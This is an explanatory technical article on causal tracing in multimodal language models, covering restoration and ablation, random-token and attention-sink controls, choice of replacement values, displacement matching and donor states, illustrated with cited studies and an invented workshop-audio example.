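# Random-token and attention-sink controls in causal tracing of multimodal models

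## How causal tracing works and why it needs a control

Causal tracing is a method for finding where a neural network holds the information behind a given answer. A researcher damages the input, restores some of the network's original internal values, and measures how much of the answer returns. Alternatively, the researcher leaves the input intact, removes some internal values, and measures how much of the answer disappears. Researchers developed the method on text-only language models. Since 2023 they have applied it to models that also accept images, audio and video, often to test whether information has moved from one modality (kind of input) to another. For example, if a model is given a film of someone at a workbench, researchers can test whether the internal values for the picture come to contain information that only the soundtrack could have supplied.

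A change in the model's answer does not by itself show that the altered parts held the relevant information. Disturbing a network's computation at all can change its output, whatever information the altered parts held, and this effect is called generic disruption. The usual control is to repeat the same intervention elsewhere in the input, either at random positions or at positions that receive a great deal of the model's attention, and compare the results. How informative the comparison is depends on exactly what the researcher alters, so this section explains the method first.

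### One sequence out of three kinds of input

Most current multimodal models are built around a language model, which processes a sequence of tokens. Each token occupies one position in the sequence and represents a piece of text, a patch of an image or a slice of audio. One example is Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that researchers have used for tracing. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), its tokenizer splits text into words and word fragments from a vocabulary of 151,643 entries. Its vision encoder cuts each image into patches 14 pixels wide and merges every two-by-two block, so one image token covers 28 by 28 pixels. Its audio encoder takes a spectrogram, a chart of the strength of each frequency over time, and produces one token for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound.

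The conversion can be simple. In *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), a single linear map turns each image patch into a token before a shared encoder processes it. Models differ more in how much of the input one token covers. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), one audio token covers about 160 milliseconds, so a ten-second clip yields about 62 audio tokens, compared with 250 in the earlier Qwen2.5-Omni. An experiment that alters fifty audio tokens therefore affects two seconds of sound in Qwen2.5-Omni and about eight in Qwen3.5-Omni.

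For video with sound, Qwen2.5-Omni divides the timeline into chunks of two seconds and places the visual tokens of each chunk ahead of its audio tokens. In the notation of *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026), a study of token compression, the result is

X = [V₁, A₁, V₂, A₂, …, V_T, A_T]

where V₁ stands for all the visual tokens of the first chunk and A₁ for all its audio tokens. The text of the question joins the same sequence. From here on the language model runs the same operations on every token, whichever modality it came from.

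### Hidden states and attention

Each token enters the language model as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer in turn computes a new vector for every token. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. The hidden states form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other, and causal tracing overwrites chosen cells of that grid.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as

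h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

h_i(l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l, m is the output of a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time, and a is the output of attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. For each token, attention assigns non-negative weights that sum to one across the tokens available to it, then takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. If a visual token gives weight to an audio token, the visual token's next hidden state contains some information from the audio. Cross-modal transfer inside the language model happens through one or more of these attention steps.

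In models of this type, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the layout above, the visual tokens of the first chunk precede every audio token, so they cannot contain audio information, whereas visual tokens from the second chunk onward can. The model computes its answer from the last token's final hidden state, so any visual or audio information that affects the answer must reach that position through attention. Restoring that state recovers the original answer completely by construction, so a large effect there does not show where the information was earlier.

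### The three runs

The reasoning behind causal tracing comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates a treatment's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, use the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, which also affects their recovery, and the drug's indirect effect is the part that runs through the aspirin. In their language model experiments, the intermediate variables are neurons and attention heads. They gave the model the prompt "The nurse said that" and set a single component to the value it would have had if "nurse" were replaced with "man". They then measured how far this shifted the balance between "he" and "she" while the prompt itself stayed the same.

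They also tested a copy of GPT-2 small with random, untrained weights. The total effect on their dataset of professions was 0.12, compared with 112.28 in the trained model. This difference shows that the bias comes from training, but it cannot show that one component matters more than another. Random-token and attention-sink controls are meant to check claims of that kind.

Meng and colleagues turned the idea into the procedure that later studies copy. They used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The procedure runs the same model three times.

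1. In the clean run the researcher feeds in the intact input, records the probability of the correct answer and saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run the researcher damages the part of the input that the answer depends on. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name. The probability of the correct answer drops.
3. In the restored run the researcher feeds in the corrupted input again but overwrites a chosen set of hidden states, S, with the values saved from the clean run. The rest of the computation proceeds from there without further interference.

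The indirect effect (IE) of the set is the gain over the corrupted run:

IE(S) = P_restored(answer) − P_corrupted(answer)

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, raised that probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points (the average indirect effect, or IE), nearly half of the 18.6 points lost to corruption. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall stored facts.

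Others have disputed the word "stored". In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider the thesis an oversimplification at best. They cite earlier work by Hase and colleagues, which found discrepancies between tracing results and the effects of editing the model. A large IE still shows that restoring these states is enough to move the answer in these prompts, but it doesn't establish that the model stores the fact there.

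*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first causal tracing tool for a model of images and text. The model was BLIP, an older design in which the question encoder draws on the image vectors through a separate attention step, rather than processing them in the same sequence as the words. Palit and colleagues corrupted all 577 patch vectors of the image, then restored single hidden states of the question tokens or of the answer decoder. They divided the gain from restoration by the total loss from corruption, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. On 200 questions about colour, almost all the recovery came from the final layers. They suggested that either vision plays no part until late, or the final layers override whatever the earlier ones contributed. BLIP's design gives the second explanation some support,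 because the image vectors remain corrupted throughout the restored run and can corrupt a restored state again in later layers.

Palit and colleagues reported no random-token control. The omission matters less in a sweep over every individual token, because the map shows the results for all the other tokens. A study that restores only one group of tokens, chosen on the basis of a hypothesis, has no such comparison unless it adds one.

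Causal tracing becomes useful across modalities when researchers corrupt one modality and restore tokens of another. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, replaced speech and other sounds with silence and restored the hidden states of text tokens. They kept only examples that the model answered correctly in the clean run and wrongly in the corrupted one, with a drop in the probability of the right answer, because the share of probability recovered means little if there was no drop. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs*, blanked out either the sound or the picture and restored tokens of the other. The input of the restored modality is therefore identical in the clean and corrupted runs. If only the sound differs, any difference between a visual token's saved states in the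 two runs must come from the sound.

### Ablation and restoration test different things

Ablation works in the opposite direction. The researcher starts from a normal run, removes a token's information by replacing its vector or blocking other tokens from attending to it, and checks whether the answer gets worse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoration tests whether the states are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while ablation tests whether they are necessary to keep it.

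Ablation and restoration can disagree without either being wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with logic gates, and the same can happen with audio and video. Suppose attention has copied the identity of a sound into two groups of visual tokens, and either copy is enough for the answer. Ablating one group changes nothing because the other copy remains, but restoring one group recovers the answer. If the answer instead needs both groups, each holding half of the necessary information, ablating either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. A researcher who ran only ablation in the first case, or only restoration in the second, would wrongly rule out tokens that matter.

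Ablation can make an important token look minor because some components take over when others fail. In one set of experiments that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. With restoration, a strong effect from a token's clean state at layer 20 does not show where the transfer took place, because that state already contains everything that reached the token in layers 1 to 19.

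### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model receives a clip of a workshop and a four-choice question about which tool is running. The picture alone does not reveal the tool, but the sound identifies it as a drill. The researcher hypothesizes that the visual tokens covering the workbench have picked up the identity of the sound, and makes these tokens the target set. The researcher silences the audio and restores the target set, then silences the audio again and restores the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens.

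| Run | Probability of "drill" | Gain over the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | |
| Corrupted (audio silenced) | 0.20 | |
| Target set restored | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Random tokens restored | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The raw effect of the target set is 0.30, half of the 0.60 lost to corruption. The same number of visual tokens, picked without regard to the workbench, yields 0.15, so the raw effect alone overstates the support for the workbench. The part that depends on which tokens were chosen is the contrast, the effect of the target set minus the effect of the control on the same examples, which is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15.

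Had the random tokens brought the probability to 0.50 as well, the contrast would be zero and the hypothesis about the workbench would have no support, with the raw effect of 0.30 exactly as large as before. Had they left it at 0.20, all of the 0.30 would count. The raw effect is the same in all three cases and cannot tell them apart. (One draw of random tokens may also be lucky or unlucky, so a real study needs many draws and a significance test.)

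### What else could have moved the answer

At least four explanations fit a raw effect like the 0.30 above, and no single control deals with all of them.

| Explanation | What tests it |
|---|---|
| The target tokens hold the information | The target's effect exceeds that of every suitable control |
| Any tokens in that number would do | Random-token control |
| Any heavily attended tokens would do | Attention-sink control |
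| The altered state never occurs in normal operation, and the model reacts to that | A more natural replacement, with equal strength on target and control |

In multimodal models, restoring any other set of the same number of tokens may work just as well, because useful information often sits in unexpected places. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, corrupted images and restored one visual token at a time. In CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the object in question was only 0.062. Their overlap measure gives a low score even to a patch that lies wholly inside a large object, but several of the most influential tokens had no overlap with the object at all. A researcher who treats the background as empty and takes control tokens from it may therefore be choosing informative ones.

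Some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive far more attention than their content seems to warrant. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-8B, about four image tokens per picture received 66% of the attention from the question to the image at the most extreme layer. If a target set consists of heavily attended tokens, its effect may also come from that attention rather than from anything about the workbench. A random control that takes one token in twenty would miss all four sinks about four times out of five, so the control has to include sinks deliberately, which requires a way to detect them.

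Unnatural states are the hardest explanation to rule out, because every intervention produces some combination of values that no real input would. Setting values to zero is the clearest example, and the table of methods in *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, lists it as out of distribution by construction. Noise has a similar problem. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) traced a task in which GPT-2 works out which of two people receives an object. Earlier work had found that one attention head helps with the task, but the head appeared harmful when they corrupted the input with noise, though not when they swapped in another name. Their evidence, which they call tentative, is consistent with the suspicion that noise disrupted the head's normal function and the trace recorded that disruption.

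A random-token control removes part of this problem. If the target and control tokens undergo the same replacement in the same number of places, the subtraction cancels any effect due only to the number of places altered. It doesn't cancel differences in how much the replacement changes the tokens. If the target tokens have unusually large vectors, setting them to zero is a larger change than setting average tokens to zero, and the contrast will include that difference.

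### What the random control measures in a restoration

In an ablation, losing relevant information and damaging the model more generally can both lower the answer's probability. If the workshop model is disturbed badly enough, its answers may drift toward guessing, which with four options means a probability of 0.25 for "drill". General disruption alone could therefore cause a fall from 0.80 to 0.25. Ablating random tokens provides a baseline, because it shows how far the probability falls under a similar disturbance when the tokens are not chosen to test the hypothesis.

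With restoration, however, drift toward guessing would not explain the gain from random tokens. It could raise the probability only from 0.20 to 0.25, and the random tokens reached 0.35. More fundamentally, overwriting a visual token with its clean state has an effect only to the extent that the clean and corrupted states differ. Because the picture is untouched, they differ only by what came from the sound. The visual tokens of the first chunk precede all the audio, so their two states are the same and restoring them does nothing. For later tokens, restoration puts back the sound's contribution. Some disruption remains possible, because the restored run mixes clean and corrupted states in a way that no real clip would, but a gain from random tokens more likely comes from cross-modal information that those tokens held.

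Jung and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) with the sound blanked out and found that restoring all 1,440 visual tokens raised the probability of the original answer by 9.61 percentage points. Restoring a random 603 of them raised it by 4.24 points. So 42% of the tokens produced 44% of the effect, about what one would expect if a good part of the sound's contribution were scattered across the visual tokens.

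The random control in a restoration mainly tests location. In the workshop example, the contrast between target and random tokens measures how much more information the workbench tokens hold than an equal number of visual tokens elsewhere. The 0.15 that random tokens recovered is not a noise floor, so subtracting it does not remove error from the target's effect. A contrast of zero would be evidence against the workbench being special, but information from the soundtrack could still have spread throughout the picture.

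## Choosing the intervention and matching its strength

Subtracting a control's effect from the target's effect cancels generic disruption only if both sets of tokens were disturbed similarly. In an ablation, the size of the disturbance depends on what the researcher substitutes for a token's hidden state. In a restoration, the replacement is always the clean state, so the researcher instead chooses how to damage the input beforehand. Either choice can change which layers and tokens look important.

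### What to put in a token's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can hurt a model, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about this input that later layers would have used. Spoofing is harm from the new value itself. The new value may resemble the one for a different input, so the model answers as if it had received that input. It may also contradict the states the researcher did not change, producing a combination that never arose in training. A researcher testing whether a token holds information wants to measure deletion, so spoofing is part of the generic disruption.

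| Replacement | What later layers receive | Does it still depend on this input? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | No |
| Mean | The average of that state over many inputs | No |
| Gaussian noise | The original vector plus random numbers | Partly |
| State from another input | The vector the model computed for a randomly chosen example | No |
| Learned constant | One fixed vector, tuned to do as little harm as possible | No |
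| Blocked attention | The original vector, out of reach of chosen tokens | Yes, for every token that can still attend to it |

Zeroing the hidden state is the least selective option. It removes both the information specific to this input and everything the token shares with other tokens, and the size of the change equals the hidden state's full norm.

Replacing a state with its mean over many inputs removes only the information specific to the current input. For example, the mean state at one position over a thousand pictures still marks that position as part of a picture. The mean has the smallest mean squared distance of any constant to the states it replaces, so it changes them less on average than zero does. However, it may not resemble any of the states that were averaged.

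Gaussian noise obscures the information in token vectors by adding random numbers to them. Zhang and Nanda used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. Weaker noise would leave more of the information intact, while stronger noise would push the vectors further from any the model saw in training.

A state taken from another input looks normal in isolation because the model produced it. But it can conflict with its new context, such as a concert's visual token in a workshop clip. A stricter version reduces this conflict by taking the state from a paired input that differs in one relevant respect, such as the names in a sentence. However, this keeps whatever the two inputs share, and it requires constructing the pairs.

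The learned constant is Li and Janson's own proposal, which they call optimal ablation. They choose the vector

a* = arg min over a of E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

where M(X) is the model's normal output for input X, M(X, a) is its output when the ablated part has the value a, and L is the loss, a measure of how far the two outputs differ. They start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average. Any such replacement is a fixed vector or a random draw among fixed vectors, and the average loss over a draw cannot be lower than the loss of the best vector in it.

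Li and Janson compared the replacements on GPT-2 small, using the task of identifying which of two people receives an object. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the learned constant added 11.1% as much loss as zero did, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a state from another input. Like the other replacements, the learned constant holds no information about the original input, so they attribute the extra loss from the others to spoofing. States from other inputs added more loss than the mean, even though the model had produced them. Conflict with the surrounding states apparently matters more here than whether a vector is natural by itself.

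The component ranking from zero ablation also had a correlation of only 0.590 with the ranking from paired inputs, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.907 for the learned constant. Zero is therefore a poor default, because a contrast between target and control depends on ranking them correctly. These figures are for heads and feed-forward blocks, and the gaps may differ for sets of tokens. Anyone who learns a constant for the target set should also learn one for each control set. Otherwise the target's replacement disrupts the model least, and the controls look too damaging.

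Blocking attention stops chosen tokens from attending to a hidden state without editing the state itself. The researcher sets the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to one. The blocked tokens then have a weight of zero, and the remaining weights grow to compensate. If the last token gives 40% of its attention to the target set, blocking that set multiplies every other weight by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Blocking a control set of the same size that receives 2% multiplies the other weights by only 1.02. To reduce this mismatch, the attention-sink control matches control tokens by the attention they receive. Blocking also stops only the direct route, so information that moved into another token at an earlier layer still reaches the answer.

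### Corrupting a picture

Restoration needs a corrupted run, which is harder to produce for pictures than for text. In text experiments, noise usually covers fewer than five tokens. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to all the visual tokens (576 per picture in LLaVA and 729 in multimodal Phi-2) and to the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building". Restoring clean values then recovered no causal states in either the feed-forward blocks or attention, even when they restored ten adjacent layers at once.

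That failure is weak evidence about where these models store visual information. Basu and colleagues attribute it to the amount of noise, which made the model's clean behaviour hard to recover. When nearly every other visual token remains corrupted, a restored state may contain the right information and still fail to change the answer. A control would not have revealed the problem, because the target and control would both have shown effects near zero.

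So they left the picture intact and replaced the words that refer to it. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they changed "Which city is this building located in?" to a question about the Taj Mahal, which the model can answer without the picture. The probability of "Seattle" dropped. Restoration now produced clear effects in LLaVA's first four feed-forward layers, even when they restored one layer at a time. In the text-only model LLaMA, the effects were in layers 4 to 7 and appeared only when they restored five layers together.

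The new procedure can show where the words "this building" pick up information, but it cannot test whether a particular group of visual tokens held that information. In LLaVA's usual prompt, the picture comes before the question and tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the visual tokens have the same hidden states in both runs and restoring them would change nothing. For that part of the study, Basu and colleagues examined attention instead and found that the constraint words drew mainly on the last 36 or so of the 576 visual tokens. They suggest that these tokens summarize the picture, but leave that hypothesis to future work. Attention this concentrated also calls for an attention-sink control.

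Another option is to swap the whole picture for another natural one. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, using pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as the animal lying on the grass (a puppy or a goat), a person's facial expression or the state of an object. To corrupt the text, they replaced both answer options in the question with wrong options of the same token length from another example. They ran these swaps on LLaVA and on BLIP, the older model in which Palit and colleagues had used noise. Only the last feed-forward layer stood out when noise was added to the picture, but the middle layers also stood out when the picture was swapped. Pairs edited by an image generator gave much the same pattern in BLIP.

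Golovanevsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the swap is the better method, partly because earlier work had also found that middle layers matter. That support is not fully independent, because one of the earlier studies they rely on, by Meng and colleagues, used Gaussian noise on text. A stronger argument for the swap is that it gives the model a familiar kind of input. It is less suited to token-level work because two photographs differ in more than their labels. Restoring a visual token from the background of the puppy picture may also restore the colour of the grass, along with any trace of the puppy. Editing one region of a single photograph keeps the rest closer to the original, though the image generator can introduce errors such as extra fingers.

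They also found that swapping pictures changed BLIP's logit difference (the gap between its scores for the right and wrong answers) by up to 20%, while swapping text changed it by 6%. They suggest that BLIP relies more on the picture, but this follows only if the two swaps were equally strong. A goat may differ more from a puppy than one pair of answer options does from another.

### How far noise changes the result

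Zhang and Nanda made the most careful comparison of noise with swaps, using text. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and repeated the trace of GPT-2 XL with both kinds of corruption. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, and swapping the names produced one between a fifth and a half as high. They do not conclude that noise inflated the peak, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

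Zhang and Nanda's work on the two-name task shows how noise could distort a trace. GPT-2 small has a few attention heads that copy the right name to the output. On clean sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the roles of the two names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention between the names, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean output of the heads that steer the copying. This recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after a swap (where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. The restored values were clean in both cases, but the copying heads that had to use them worked normally only after the swap.

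Golovanevsky and colleagues cite this study for the claim that noise can produce "illusory" results. Zhang and Nanda wrote that it conceivably could. They recommend swaps wherever suitable pairs exist and keep noise as a fallback, which seems the right reading of their evidence. (Jung and colleagues hedged by using three corruption methods in their audio-visual study.)

The part of the input that the researcher corrupts also matters. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name-copying heads when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the other name, almost every variant of the method found all three heads. A multimodal study that only silences the soundtrack traces the information that the silence removed and can miss other shared information.

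### Probability or logit difference

The metric can change which tokens look special. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward outputs at every position of the factual prompts and compared the effects at the last and middle tokens of the subject's name. After word swaps, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when they measured probability and 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. A logit is the score the model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

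Part of the reason is that the same change in logit changes the probability by different amounts, depending on where it started. Suppose a restoration adds 1 to the logit of "drill" and leaves the other answers alone. If "drill" started at 0.20, its probability rises to 0.40. If it started at 0.02, it rises to 0.05. Examples in which the corruption left the answer fairly likely therefore dominate an average over examples.

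Probability also cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the corrupted probability was 0.03, so a component that hurts the answer could lower it by at most 0.03, and their method did not detect a head that does hurt the answer. The same limit can bias a random-token control. Some draws will help the answer and others will hurt it, but near zero only the helpful draws can noticeably change the probability, which raises the average effect and makes the contrast too small.

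Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which also cancels any effect that raises the logits of all candidate answers equally. For example, restoring a set of tokens might make the model more likely to name any tool, not the correct one in particular. The measure compares the correct answer with a wrong one, which multiple-choice questions supply. For open questions, the researcher has to choose the wrong answer, and the result may depend on that choice.

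### Why equal token counts are not enough

Many studies match the control to the target only by number of tokens, which leaves the size of each change unmatched. A direct measure is displacement, the distance between a token's old and new vectors, summed over the altered tokens:

D(S) = Σ ‖h′_i − h_i‖, for all tokens i in S

Here h_i is the hidden state before the intervention, h′_i is the state after it, and the bars stand for the length of the difference. In an invented example, a researcher sets the hidden states of two groups of 30 tokens to zero, so each token's displacement equals the length of h_i.

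| Set | Vectors before the ablation | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 30 tokens | 27 of length 20 and 3 of length 420 | 540 + 1,260 = 1,800 |
| Control, 30 tokens | 30 of length 20 | 600 |

Ablation moves the target three times as far as the control, and three of the target's tokens account for 70% of its movement. If ablating the target lowers the probability twice as much as ablating the control, the researcher can't tell whether the target held more information or was just changed more. Drawing more control sets won't resolve this when nearly all of them consist of short vectors.

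The researcher can choose control tokens whose total displacement is close to the target's, if enough of them exist. The researcher can also move both sets only part of the way toward their replacements, at several strengths, and compare them where their displacements are equal. In the example, the target's displacement would reach 600 a third of the way to its replacement. Partial movement leaves much of the target's information in place, so this comparison should accompany the full ablation rather than replace it. Dividing each effect by its displacement is less reliable because it assumes that the effect is proportional to displacement, which is rarely true in neural networks.

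Relative displacement, which divides the raw distance by the token's original length, is also a defensible measure. Most current language models rescale every hidden state to a standard size before the next block uses it, so a vector of length 420 need not have 21 times the influence of a vector of length 20. When the replacement is zero, relative displacement is exactly 1 for every token, so the two sets in the table would count as equal. A study that reports both figures lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

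Matching can greatly change the estimated effect of an intervention. In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether LLaVA-1.5 misjudges relations between objects because its attention lingers on the same parts of a picture. They mixed the attention from the previous output step into the current one, and at full strength the model's score fell from 64.39 to 47.68. Because mixing also changes how concentrated the attention is, they built a reference that had the same concentration but used only the current step's attention. With this reference, the score fell to 55.86, a loss of 8.53 points compared with 16.71 under mixing. That leaves about half of the original drop to attribute to the lingering itself.

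### Moving random neurons equally far

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* gives a clear example of a control matched on displacement. It studies text-only multilingual models, in which some feed-forward neurons behave differently for one language than for the others.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects a neuron if its values for one language barely overlap with its values for the rest. It then replaces each selected neuron's value with its average over the other languages and measures how much worse the model predicts text in the target language.

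The design selects a neuron because its values for the target language lie far from its values for other languages, so the replacement necessarily moves it a long way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons moved by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the language. This is a confound, because large damage might reflect only the size of the change.

To test this, the researchers drew random neurons from outside the selected groups, matching the number selected in each layer. They shifted each random neuron away from its average for the target language by as many of its own standard deviations as its matched selected neuron had moved, and repeated the draw with three random seeds. The selected neurons raised the model's prediction error (its negative log-likelihood) on the target language by 1.198 on average. The random neurons raised it by 0.013, about 1% as much, and by 0.006 when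 shifted half as far. In SmolLM3-3B, the selected neurons raised the error by 1.395 and the random neurons by 0.010.

The pattern across languages supports the same conclusion. Random neurons did equal damage to the target language and to the others, 0.013 each, whereas the selected neurons did only 0.006 to the other languages. The ratio of damage from selected neurons to damage from random ones was smallest for Chinese, at 15, but only 27 neurons qualified there and neither set did much damage.

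Neurons moved by the same number of standard deviations can still move by different amounts in raw units, because some vary more than others. A separate test in the same paper is evidence against unequal raw movement as the explanation. When the researchers ranked neurons by a distance measure that gives more weight to raw size and selected the same number of them, the damage was 0.62, about half that of the original selection.

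### Equal-sized perturbations, other sites and other donors

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, ran a wider set of controls, again on text-only models. They wrote physics problems in families of four that differ only in an irrelevant number, such as the torque on a second, unconnected wrench. For each family, they measured the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer when that number changed. They then knocked out four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20 families with large falls. Recovery is the share of the fall that an intervention removes, so a recovery of 1 means the irrelevant number no longer lowers the model's confidence.

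| Intervention | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| Knockout of the four heads in layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Random perturbations of equal size at the same place, twenty per family | 0.021 |
| The same knockout in layer 10 | 0.374 |
| Activations from an unrelated problem | −0.037 |
| Activations from a problem with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Activations from a problem with a distracting number that did not sway the model | 0.590 |

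The knockout has about 90 times the effect of the random perturbations, but only five times that of the same knockout in layer 10 and about three times that of the strongest donor. Reporting only the random perturbations would make the same data look far more impressive. Random vectors are an easy control to beat because Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and in a space that large a random vector is almost at right angles to any particular direction that later layers use (the typical cosine is about 0.017). Most of the perturbation is therefore in directions that have little effect.

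A recovery of 1.870 also overshoots. The model became more confident with the distracting number than with the original one, so the knockout did more than remove the distraction. When Mishra and colleagues capped each family's recovery at 1, the mean fell to 0.969. This shrinks the margin over the layer-10 knockout from about 1.5 to 0.6, or to slightly more than 0.6 if that control is capped too. To check for general damage, they measured accuracy on 40 other families, which rose from 0.700 to 0.713.

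The null result for the unrelated donor is hard to interpret, although Mishra and colleagues treat it as expected. Putting another problem's activations into these heads also deletes whatever the heads had computed about the original problem. If the knockout worked simply by deleting the influence of the distracting number, the swap should have worked too. Perhaps the donor's activations carried a similar signal from a distracting number of their own, or perhaps silencing the heads has an effect beyond the loss of information. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama-3.1-8B or in a DeepSeek model, so there is no second case that could help decide between these explanations.

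### What carries over to tokens

Neither study altered the hidden states of visual or audio tokens, so researchers can't use the 1% or the factor of 90 to predict the results of a multimodal experiment. They can still use the same designs. They can measure how far the intervention moves the target tokens' hidden states, move the control tokens' hidden states equally far, repeat the comparison at half strength, try the same intervention in another layer, and check accuracy on unrelated questions.

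One step needs adapting. A neuron's value is a single number, so its distance and sign describe the whole change. A hidden state can move the same distance in countless directions, most of which hardly matter. A better control moves each token in a direction that real inputs produce. For a control token c, the researcher takes a state r_c that the model computed at that position for another input, and sets

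h′_c = h_c + d · (r_c − h_c) / ‖r_c − h_c‖

where d is the displacement of the target token paired with c. The control then travels exactly as far as the target, toward a state that could occur. If d is much larger than the distance to r_c, the new vector overshoots it and may be unnatural after all, in which case a different control token is the better choice.

### Donor states in a restoration

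Displacement matching suits ablation better than restoration. In the workshop example, only the sound differs between the two runs, so a visual token's displacement is the change the sound caused. Requiring the control tokens to have the same displacement as the target tokens removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. The comparison can still show whether equal amounts of change matter more in one place than in another, but it can't show that the workbench tokens took up more information from the sound.

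A mismatched donor is more useful here. The researcher silences the audio as before, but replaces the target tokens' states with clean states from an unrelated example. These states have the general features of a clip with sound but hold no information about this input, so if the original answer returns, something other than restored information about the input must have caused it.

Suppose the workbench tokens' own clean states raise the probability of "drill" from 0.20 to 0.50, while donor states from a clip with a sander raise it only to 0.22. Then 0.28 of the 0.30 gain depends on the states coming from the right example. If the donor states had raised it to 0.45, most of the gain would be a general response to states from a clip with sound. Recording the probability of "sander", the donor's answer, also helps, because a rise would be positive evidence that these tokens hold the identity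 of a sound and that the model uses it.

A donor clip of another scene changes the picture as well as the sound, and moves the tokens further than their own clean states would. If the answer "drill" is not restored, the different picture may be the reason. A better donor is the same film with a different soundtrack, which changes only the part of each visual token that depends on sound. A second donor, the same film with another recording of a drill, tests how specific the information is. If it restores the answer as well as the original does, the tokens probably hold the category of the sound rather than details of this recording.

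Researchers can also apply the donor to the random tokens to test whether those tokens' gain of 0.15 in the workshop example came from scattered information about the sound. If it did, using states from the film dubbed with a sander should remove most of the gain, because that information would no longer favour "drill". Any gain that remains after the change of soundtrack does not depend on the sound of the drill.

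## Building a random-token control

The phrase "random-token control" can mean two different experiments. In one, the researcher applies the intervention at random positions and leaves the target tokens alone, which tests whether it matters which tokens are altered. In the other, the researcher puts random content in the target positions, which tests whether the answer depends on what the target tokens contain, much as a donor state from another clip does in a restoration. A target set can pass one test and fail the other, so a reader should check which control a study used when it claims that a set "beat random tokens".

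### Random content in fixed positions

In *Ablate-to-Validate*, Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) used random content to test continuous thought tokens. These are extra vectors that some vision-language models generate before they answer and then read back, as a visual scratchpad. The test keeps the picture, the question and the number of thought tokens the same and changes only the vectors. They ran one of the models, CoVT, on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, a visual benchmark.

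| Content of the thought-token positions | CoVT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 76.3% |
| The first of those vectors, repeated | 76.3% |
| Noise with the same distribution as the model's vectors | 74.7% |
| Zeros | 59.0% |
| Plain Gaussian noise | 21.4% |

Like plain noise, the matched noise contained nothing about the picture, but it lowered the score by only 1.6 points. The collapse under plain noise therefore came mostly from vectors unlike any that the model had learned to process. Without the matched-noise result, a researcher would conclude from the last row that CoVT needs the content of these tokens.

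The test can also detect tokens whose content matters. The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write out depth as a series of 100 discrete codes before judging which of several points lay nearest the camera. Random codes cut its accuracy from 71.2% to 51.3%, and correct codes raised it to 80.6%. The design also includes a run that puts the model's own vectors back unchanged. This run should have no effect, so any change indicates a bug in the implementation. The same check would be useful in an ablation at random positions.

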